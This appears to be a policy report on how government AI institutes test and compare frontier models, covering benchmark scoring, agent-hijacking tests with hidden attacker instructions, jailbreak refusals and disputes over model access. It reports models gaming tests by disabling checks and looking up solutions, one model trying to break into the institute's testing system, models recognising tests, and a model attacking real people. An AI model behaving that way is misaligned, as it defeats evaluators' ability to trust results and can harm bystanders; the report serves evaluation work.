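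That is why CAISI also used benchmarks it keeps private. In one of them, PortBench, the model has to rewrite a working program in another language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 on PortBench's tasks unless they had leaked.

This testing takes a lot of hardware. NIST has looked for companies to host open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews*. A smaller institute would probably have to rent computers too, or run fewer tests.

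For its capability tests, CAISI also had versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which the public can't get and most foreign institutes lack. A Korean institute could test GLM-5.2 without asking anyone, but it would need permission from OpenAI and Anthropic to make the same comparison. It could use CAISI's scores for the American models on public benchmarks if it copied CAISI's set-up closely.

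### What CAISI found and what Z.ai had left out

Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
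| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics, public) | 95.5% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults, public) | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles, public) | 39.3% | 32% (estimate) | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into working attacks, public) | 21.4% | No result | 38.1% | 40.7% |

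The four models look about equal in the first two rows. They differ on long practical tasks, where a model has to use tools and recover from its own mistakes, so an official who saw only those two rows would miss the differences.

Z.ai had published no results for hacking ability, agent hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had no claims to check on those subjects. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 Chinese models it reviewed.

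CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. UK AISI reached the same conclusion from its own narrow cyber tasks. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, well over twice GLM-5.2's score.

#### Hijacking

In CAISI's hijacking test, the model works as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hide an attacker's instructions in one of these and see whether the agent carries them out. They tried four malicious tasks and three hiding places. For each combination of task and hiding place, they picked whichever of 31 publicly available attacks worked best against that model in practice runs, then tested that attack on new scenarios.

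None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. That is a good result, but a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public. A score of zero can also happen by chance. For example, if 3% of attacks succeeded against a model on average, it would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through a test of 100 scenarios without being hijacked.

CAISI therefore also used an automated system that repeatedly generates new attacks tailored to the model being tested. The system needed more attempts to break GLM-5.2 than the other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, so it is better evidence for the ranking than for how often a real agent would fail.

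#### Safeguards

GLM-5.2 seems to refuse hacking requests mainly when they sound malicious. CAISI sent it 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without mentioning a victim. SaferAI found that the model refused none of its hacking tasks, which would fit this pattern if those tasks didn't sound malicious either.

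The refusals probably depend more on how a request sounds than on what the model is helping to build, so criminals could avoid them by leaving out their motives. Still, a model that refused every such task would be useless to people who defend computers. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July breach after the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked its staff as if they were attackers, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

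In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct. A detailed but wrong answer would therefore count against GLM-5.2, even though it might not help anyone make a weapon.

### How a score becomes "eight months behind"

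CAISI combines its benchmarks into a single score with a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ (theta), and each task has a difficulty, δ (delta). The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. It approaches 1 as ability rises far above difficulty, and 0 as ability falls far below it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models. The fit also lets it estimate missing results, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% in the table, which comes from a subset of the tasks.

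The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds that a model with ability θ succeeds on a task with difficulty δ are e to the power θ − δ. When two models try the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the difficulty cancels out. CAISI scales the published scores so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

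CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task | GPT-5.5 should solve it |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 61% of the time |
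| 50% of the time | 93% of the time |
| 90% of the time | 99% of the time |

The same 460-point gap can therefore be a difference of 51 percentage points on one task and nine on another. A score of 800 means nothing by itself, because adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

CAISI converts the gap in scores into months by finding the American model with a similar score. For V4 Pro this was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fits a straight line to the scores of each country's record-breaking models since late 2024, when models began to reason before answering. The American line reaches a given score roughly eight months before the Chinese one.

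V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, which doesn't change the answer much. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the best public American models gained about 460 points in the following eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, 28 points is about two weeks of progress.

The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the ones DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its own set before it saw the results, so it couldn't have dropped the tests on which DeepSeek did well. But a set chosen in advance can still favour some models over others. Using a single score also means assuming a single ability, whereas V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and trailed it by 34 points on PortBench.

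There is also some doubt about whether the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* described CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, but contrasted it with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. Two months later, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed at the level of GPT-5.2, which was only six months older.

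The two-month improvement doesn't prove that China was catching up, because some of it could come from leaving out a test on which Chinese models do poorly. The V4 Pro score had included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek's model scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. ARC-AGI-2 isn't among the 15 benchmarks described in the GLM-5.2 report. Anyone who quotes a lag in months should also say which tests were used to calculate it. The lag isn't a forecast either, so V4 Pro's successor won't necessarily match GPT-5.5 in eight months.

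### Findings that changed from one model to the next

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, was damning. NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Several of the report's main findings did not hold for the Chinese models CAISI tested next.

| Subject | DeepSeek models, September 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
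|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | The most secure one was 12 times likelier than US frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions | Not covered | No public attack worked |
| Jailbreaks | The most secure one answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for US models | Not covered | Refused most malicious hacking requests |
| Cost | A comparable US model was 35% cheaper on average | Cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks | Not covered |
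| Capability | The best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | Level with a US model eight months older | Level with a US model six months older |

CAISI's tests also changed between the reports, so the table can't show exactly how much of the improvement on hijacking and jailbreaks came from the models. But in July CAISI ran the same safeguard tests on GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and GLM-5.2 appeared harder to hijack and jailbreak than the other Chinese models, even though all three companies are under the same government.

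The models' capabilities also varied. CAISI found in late 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of one set of hacking tasks, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. Both solved 40% of another set.

The cost finding reversed within a single company. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek's V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's nearest equivalent. A price list wouldn't have settled which model was cheaper to use. DeepSeek charged less for the text its model wrote ($3.48 per million tokens, against $4.50) and for input it had already processed and stored, but more than twice as much for new input ($1.74 against $0.75). The total bill also depends on how many tokens a model needs to finish a task.

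CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons, and used DeepSeek's own prices. A ministry that runs the model itself would pay for computers and staff instead, so it cannot work out its own costs from either the 2025 or the 2026 finding.

A department that relied on the 2025 report might have rejected GLM-5.2 in the mistaken belief that, as a Chinese model, it was easy to hijack. Choosing Kimi K2.6 because GLM-5.2 did well would repeat the mistake of judging one Chinese model by another. None of these reports tested a French or Korean model, so they could hardly support a conclusion about "foreign AI".

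Findings also go out of date quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the day before CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2, and K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same cyber tests, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Each published result should therefore name the exact model version, the date and the set-up.

### Faults to look for in a comparison

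#### Safeguards that are on for one test and off for another

CAISI switched the American models' system-level safeguards off when it measured capability and on when it measured safeguards. Each choice makes sense by itself, because testing without the safeguards shows the most a model can do, and testing with them shows what a member of the public would encounter.

The ExploitBench scores, 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2, don't establish which model is more useful to a criminal. A criminal would be using the public version of Opus, with its filters on, while GLM-5.2 would help without refusing. To find out which model adds more to the danger today, an institute would also need to run the hacking tests on the public version of Opus.

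The safeguard tests were unbalanced in a different way, because they compared GLM-5.2's bare weights with complete American services. This is the right comparison for a ministry choosing between downloading GLM-5.2 and subscribing to Claude. It is not a fair way to judge how much care the two companies take, because Z.ai may have filters on its own service that CAISI didn't test. TechRepublic reported that CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights locally for its 2025 tests, so those results have the same limitation.

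CAISI stated all this in its appendix, but readers of the summary could easily miss it. An institute could avoid the confusion by publishing separate results for the bare weights, the weights with refusals trained away, and the provider's own service. It should test an American open-weight model in the same way. CAISI didn't remove GLM-5.2's refusals, so its safeguard results measure only how hard the model is to misuse through prompts.

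#### Too little effort

A weak result may mean only that the testers didn't try very hard. For each task, CAISI limited each model to about a million tokens on PortBench, half that on SWE-Bench Verified and 300 messages on ExploitBench. It ran all the models with the same simple agent software. A criminal group could spend far more on one valuable target and would build tools to suit its model.

Testing models the same way doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because the same agent software may suit one model better than another. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software and budgets. Reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark can also change. CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in early July, and UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% later that month.

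A simple check is to double the budget for a sample of tasks. If the score keeps rising, the institute should report it as a lower bound on the model's ability. An institute worried about misuse should also test a version of the model with its refusals removed.

#### Benchmarks that leak

A model may score well on a public benchmark because it saw the answers in training. GLM-5.2 came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but fell 36 points short on the private PortBench. Leaked answers could explain the larger gap on PortBench, but so could a weakness at rewriting whole programs. A fairer check would compare the model's scores on old public questions with its scores on new private ones of the same type and difficulty.

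Models can also find the answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman, two CAISI researchers, searched the centre's old records for cases where a model had solved a task by subverting it. Some models had looked up published solutions online. Others had disabled a check in the software they were supposed to repair, or crashed a server instead of exploiting the particular flaw the test called for.

The rates were low on two well-known benchmarks, at 0.3% of attempts or less for each type of cheating, but reached at least 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks. Every model that CAISI named as having cheated successfully came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so cheating may have slightly exaggerated the American lead. On CVE-Bench that lead was about 30 percentage points over DeepSeek's best model, more than cheating at this rate could explain. The records don't show that American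 models cheat more, because they held different numbers of attempts by different models.

Testers should read a sample of the full records, not just the scores, and cut off internet access wherever a task doesn't need it. A loose set-up can cause worse problems than a wrong score. In one cyber test that was accidentally impossible to solve, UK AISI caught a model running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system.

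#### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models could tell when someone was testing them. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of this ability. Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

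American models also show signs of recognizing tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of test recognition in a Claude model on about 26% of SWE-Bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model's output so often described the situation as a test (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026).

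It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests in which models control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of those where it didn't. But the most obviously dangerous requests may also look the most like tests, and the model might have refused those anyway. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct answer, but still took the dangerous action.

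Experiments that add or remove a model's thoughts about being tested get around this problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes their results as mixed. In one study, changing these thoughts affected how often models acted covertly, but in another it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, so its written reasoning is incomplete evidence.

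Testers can read all of the reasoning an open-weight model writes, while closed providers often return only a summary or nothing. An institute should report how often the model mentioned being tested, and give the results with and without those cases. It can also build tests from real office documents and code, so that they are harder for the model to tell apart from ordinary work.

The institutes have no complete guide to this testing. A July guide by their international network, NAAIMES (2026), covers automated evaluations but not safeguard testing, building new tests or interpreting results. It also refers testers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on its draft guide, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Until such practices are established, an institute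 should publish its test settings in full, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

### Questions that no test can answer

Testing works best on questions about what a model can do and how easily users can overcome its refusals. Many other questions are about the company, and the model's weights contain little or no evidence for answering them.

| Question to the provider | What testing can show | What it can't show |
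|---|---|---|
| Where do users' prompts go, and who can read them? | Nothing, if the institute tests only the weights | Storage, staff access and government orders |
| Does the hosted service run the published model? | Whether the two give similar answers today | Whether the company will change the service tomorrow |
| What was in the training data? | That a text was probably there, if the model can recite it | The full list of sources, or how the company got them |
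| Who decided what the model says about politics? | What it says | Who gave the instructions |
| Is there a backdoor? | That one exists, if testers happen to find it | That none exists |
| Which result would have stopped the release? | Whether the model has a dangerous ability | Whether the company had set a limit or looked at it |
| What has gone wrong inside the company? | Whether the model misbehaves in similar conditions | Past incidents, unreleased models and gaps in monitoring |

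Testers also can't determine whether a provider stole another developer's weights. Some people suspected DeepSeek of this when its R1 model caused alarm in early 2025. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* concluded that outsiders had no way to find out, although the lack of other signs made theft unlikely. Probably only the victim would notice, because the files are so large.

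An institute can still use test results to ask questions in its next letter that are harder for the provider to answer vaguely. Before July 2026, an institute could have asked Z.ai only whether it had tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability. Now it can point out that the model attempted all ten of CAISI's exploit tasks without refusing, and ask whether Z.ai saw the same behaviour before publishing the weights. If Z.ai says yes, the institute can ask who approved the release and why. If not, the institute has learned that the company published a capable hacking model without running a test that a government centre finished in three weeks.

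## What to do when access is refused

Anyone could download GLM-5.2 and test it without Z.ai's permission, but an institute can't download Claude or GPT-6. It depends on the provider for access, and the events of 2026 showed that it may also depend on the provider's government.

### Who had Mythos in the spring

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to help them fix their software before others had such a tool. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

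The European Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to its most advanced cyber model without getting it. By mid-May the two had met four or five times, while OpenAI was already sharing its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds, so the refusal may not have been entirely Anthropic's choice. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested another reason: UK AISI had a proven record, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". If Law is right, institutes get access partly by having tested well before, which puts those that have never had access at a disadvantage.

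Anthropic then agreed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). In mid-June, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, listed ENISA among the organisations that already had the model. But on 1 July the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The US government had intervened by then.

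### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

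Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

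On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). Anthropic restored it to a group of American organisations first. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

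A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had tested both versions before their release. One peer complained that Anthropic had released the model even though the institute had found ways around its safeguards. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay a launch, but Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records no promise from the minister to grant it. Early access let the government warn British companies about the model but gave it no say over the release.

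When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it would give the US government more early access, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. The announcement included no comparable promise to foreign institutes, although UK AISI did test Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5.

### September: Mythos 5.1 stays in the United States

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Around the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

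Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the gap when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the member of Parliament who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. This was reassuring about the other models, but left open whether Mythos 5.1 was one of those jumps.

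On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*). Both companies declined to comment and the White House did not reply.

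The request is therefore fairly well established, but its link to Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and the model had come out more than three weeks before the story. The request may have been older than the story, or Anthropic may have decided after June to clear everything with Washington first. An institute would need to persuade American officials in the first case and Anthropic in the second.

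### The reported reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. It credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026).

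Later tests are better evidence that access resumed. UK AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its November release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI said the institute had also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. American agencies may still go first, and outsiders could not tell if a British test started a week after an American one.

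### The American reason and the objections to it

The White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This is partly reasonable, because a model that finds unknown software flaws gives whoever has it first a chance to repair or exploit them. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so making Britain wait leaves them exposed for longer. The reason also applies much better to a model like Mythos than to every new frontier model.

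In public the British government objected only mildly, saying of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone." Officials were blunter with the Financial Times, which reported their concern about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only Washington would get to review frontier models. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, had argued in May that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models Europe saw.

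American officials could have made a different case for caution by citing a UK AISI cyber test in July, during which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), and American companies had also lost control of agents. Still, an institute that asks for a dangerous model should expect questions about how it will contain the model.

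### What an institute can still do

#### Test after release

An institute that waits for the public version can't warn anyone before release, and it may learn much less from testing that version. When Fable 5.2 blocks a hacking request, for example, Anthropic sends the user an answer from the older Opus 4.8. A tester who didn't separate out those answers would partly be measuring Opus 4.8.

UK AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, show how much a test of only the public version of a model can miss. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. The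 institute used a version without the public model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks, so a tester with an ordinary account probably couldn't have repeated the result.

Some models also have no public release to wait for. An institute could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes, but it would then be testing as a customer, on the company's terms.

#### Rely on another government's results

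An institute that relies on another institute's test results can't choose the tests. The UK's institute, for example, is unlikely to test how well a model attacks a Korean bank's software unless South Korea asks it to.

It also needs to see how the other government did the testing. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A Japanese official can make little use of that statement without knowing which attacks CAISI tried and how long it spent on them.

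The British report on Zero Energy is far more useful because it describes the test's weaknesses. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, one important Windows defence was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Foreign readers can use those details to judge how far the result applies in their own country.

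#### Test jointly

An institute without access can send its tasks to a partner that has it, or send staff to work there. It then has to reveal its private tasks to the partner and probably share control over what they publish. If the partner is UK AISI, the arrangement also fails whenever Britain loses access.

Testing jointly with CAISI would remove most of the delay the White House wanted to impose. But American officials might still refuse, because foreign testers would learn about dangerous flaws before American agencies had repaired them.

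#### Ask for documents instead

A provider that can't share a model may still be free to share outside testers' full reports, sample transcripts and a list of known jailbreaks. Without access, the institute can't check the model independently. It should ask for these materials even when it gets access, because it can't learn about past incidents or unreleased models through testing.

The institute should also ask exactly which version each tester had. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that version was better at AI research than the released one. In another case, outside testers could easily get a weaker version than the one released.

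A European Commission spokesperson said in May that the Commission would use its AI Act powers to get access to Anthropic's Mythos "if needed" once those powers took effect in August, according to IAPP. The powers would work best when the company itself had chosen to refuse. If a US export control forbade access, Anthropic would have to break American law to obey the Commission, or perhaps keep the model off the EU market.

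#### Make access a condition of public contracts

A government can refuse to buy a model its institute hasn't tested, but only if it is prepared to go without the model, which may be hard. Butcher notes that Britain plans to use frontier AI to defend government departments from cyberattacks. Holding out for access could leave those departments with weaker defences.

A more modest contract would require the company, where the law allows, to tell the department buying its model whenever another government has asked the company to delay or withhold access. The department could also keep each new version out of sensitive work until the institute has tested it. This doesn't need the company's cooperation, since an institute can test what its government has bought.

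#### Publish the refusal

Britain usually avoids publicizing gaps in its access to models. In January, a member of Parliament asked which companies had given the institute early access to their latest models, and Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In September, the press and de Zoete's letter made the gap in access public, and access reportedly returned within about six weeks of the Mythos 5.1 launch. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the publicity helped restore it.

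An institute that publishes a refusal may lose some goodwill, and readers may wrongly conclude that the company has something to hide. A routine list would reduce both problems. For every major model, the institute could record whether it asked for access, what it received and when, and who refused if anyone did. For Mythos 5.1, the institute might have had to record that it didn't know whether Anthropic or the White House had made the decision.

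Institutes can combine these options, and most should start by asking for the documents, because that takes almost no effort. They can then offer their tasks to a partner, test the public version when it appears, and report publicly what they could not test.

### An open model from a silent company

With Chinese providers, the difficulty is usually the reverse. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven* reports that UK AISI tested DeepSeek's downloadable model without help from the company and found that the model's safeguards against hacking requests often failed when testers asked again.

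| What the assessor wants | Open model, silent company | Closed model, cooperative company |
|---|---|---|
| The model's full abilities | Anyone can remove the refusals and test, given enough computers | Testers can measure them if the provider supplies a version without safeguards |
| A warning before release | None; criminals get the model on the same day | Often days or weeks |
| A test that others can repeat | Yes, for as long as someone keeps the files | Only while the provider keeps that version available and allows it |
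| A look inside the model | Yes, with the weights | Usually only with the company's help |
| Training data, incidents and unreleased models | Whatever the company has published | The company's account, perhaps with records |

Cooperation can produce excellent research. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt UK AISI's July incident as a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

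But the institute could run the same kind of experiment on a downloaded model. Only a cooperative company can give it time with the model before its release and answers about things that aren't in the model.

When its access is working, UK AISI probably learns more overall from a cooperative closed provider than from an open-model provider. Most other institutes don't have that access. The Japanese institute could learn more about what DeepSeek's open model can do than about what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, though it would know much less about how DeepSeek runs its business than about how OpenAI does. DeepSeek's model would also be easier to check if the institute had to choose one for a ministry to run on its own servers. The institute would do better to talk to OpenAI if it wanted to know what was coming next year.

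### If Chinese developers closed their strongest models

Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 closed, then announced on 19 July that Qwen 3.8 would be open. Two days earlier, President Xi Jinping had endorsed "open source and openness" in a speech in Shanghai. Colville argues in ASPI's newsletter that this slogan refers broadly to sharing technology and leaves room to withhold the most advanced models. Reuters has reported that China's leaders discussed restricting foreign access to some of the country's AI.

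A foreign institute would then face a closed model from a company that doesn't answer its letters. It might be able to use the hosted service, but the company could read its test prompts and change the model between tests. If the Chinese government also insisted on testing first, the British government could hardly ask an allied minister to intervene, as Narayan reportedly did in Washington.

The public would gain something too, because criminals could no longer download the strongest Chinese models and strip out their refusals. Older models would remain available to both criminals and institutes. Institutes could keep testing them, but would learn less and less about the models Chinese companies were selling.

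An institute can prepare by saving copies of the current weights and asking for access before it needs it. Alibaba is a sensible company to start with because it has kept a flagship model closed before. The institute could ask now what Alibaba would let foreign testers see of its next closed flagship model.

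## Comparing and publishing results across jurisdictions

An institute that can't test a model may have to rely on another country's results, so it needs to know whether two institutes testing the same model would agree. GLM-5.2 is a good case because UK AISI and CAISI both tested it within weeks of its release in June 2026, mostly on different tasks.

### GLM-5.2 in London and Washington

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, and with attacks on simulated computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

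| Test | Limit on effort | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Five attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens each | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | Ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking benchmarks | A million weighted tokens or 300 messages per task | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
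| CAISI, all subjects | Varied by benchmark | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

The two institutes' findings on hacking benchmarks agree, which is reassuring because they used different tasks. But their methods weren't completely independent, because CAISI ran its agents with Inspect, testing software that UK AISI built. A fault in Inspect could have affected both results.

The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack, in which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or had trouble sustaining a long plan. It treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer of them.

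A lag in months is also a coarse measure. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out less than three months apart, so lags of "four months" and "seven months" differ by only one Anthropic upgrade. If Anthropic had released another model between those two, the reported lag might have been five months.

The limits on effort are hard to compare because CAISI and UK AISI may count tokens differently. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and CAISI counts most of that rereading at 2% of its length. It counts new input at 23% and the model's own output in full. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, rereads 50,000 tokens at each, takes in 100,000 tokens of new material and writes 60,000. CAISI would count about 183,000 tokens, less than a fifth of its limit. If UK AISI counts every token equally, the same run would use about 5 million, twice its limit for one attempt.

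UK AISI's range of four to seven months also fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model it covers. In The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on that test must be more than seven months.

The strongest closed models can be much better than open ones even when the lag is short. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched a model from before those jumps. UK AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps, so readers should not have taken "four months behind" to mean that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview by August.

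### Kimi K3: one report from two governments

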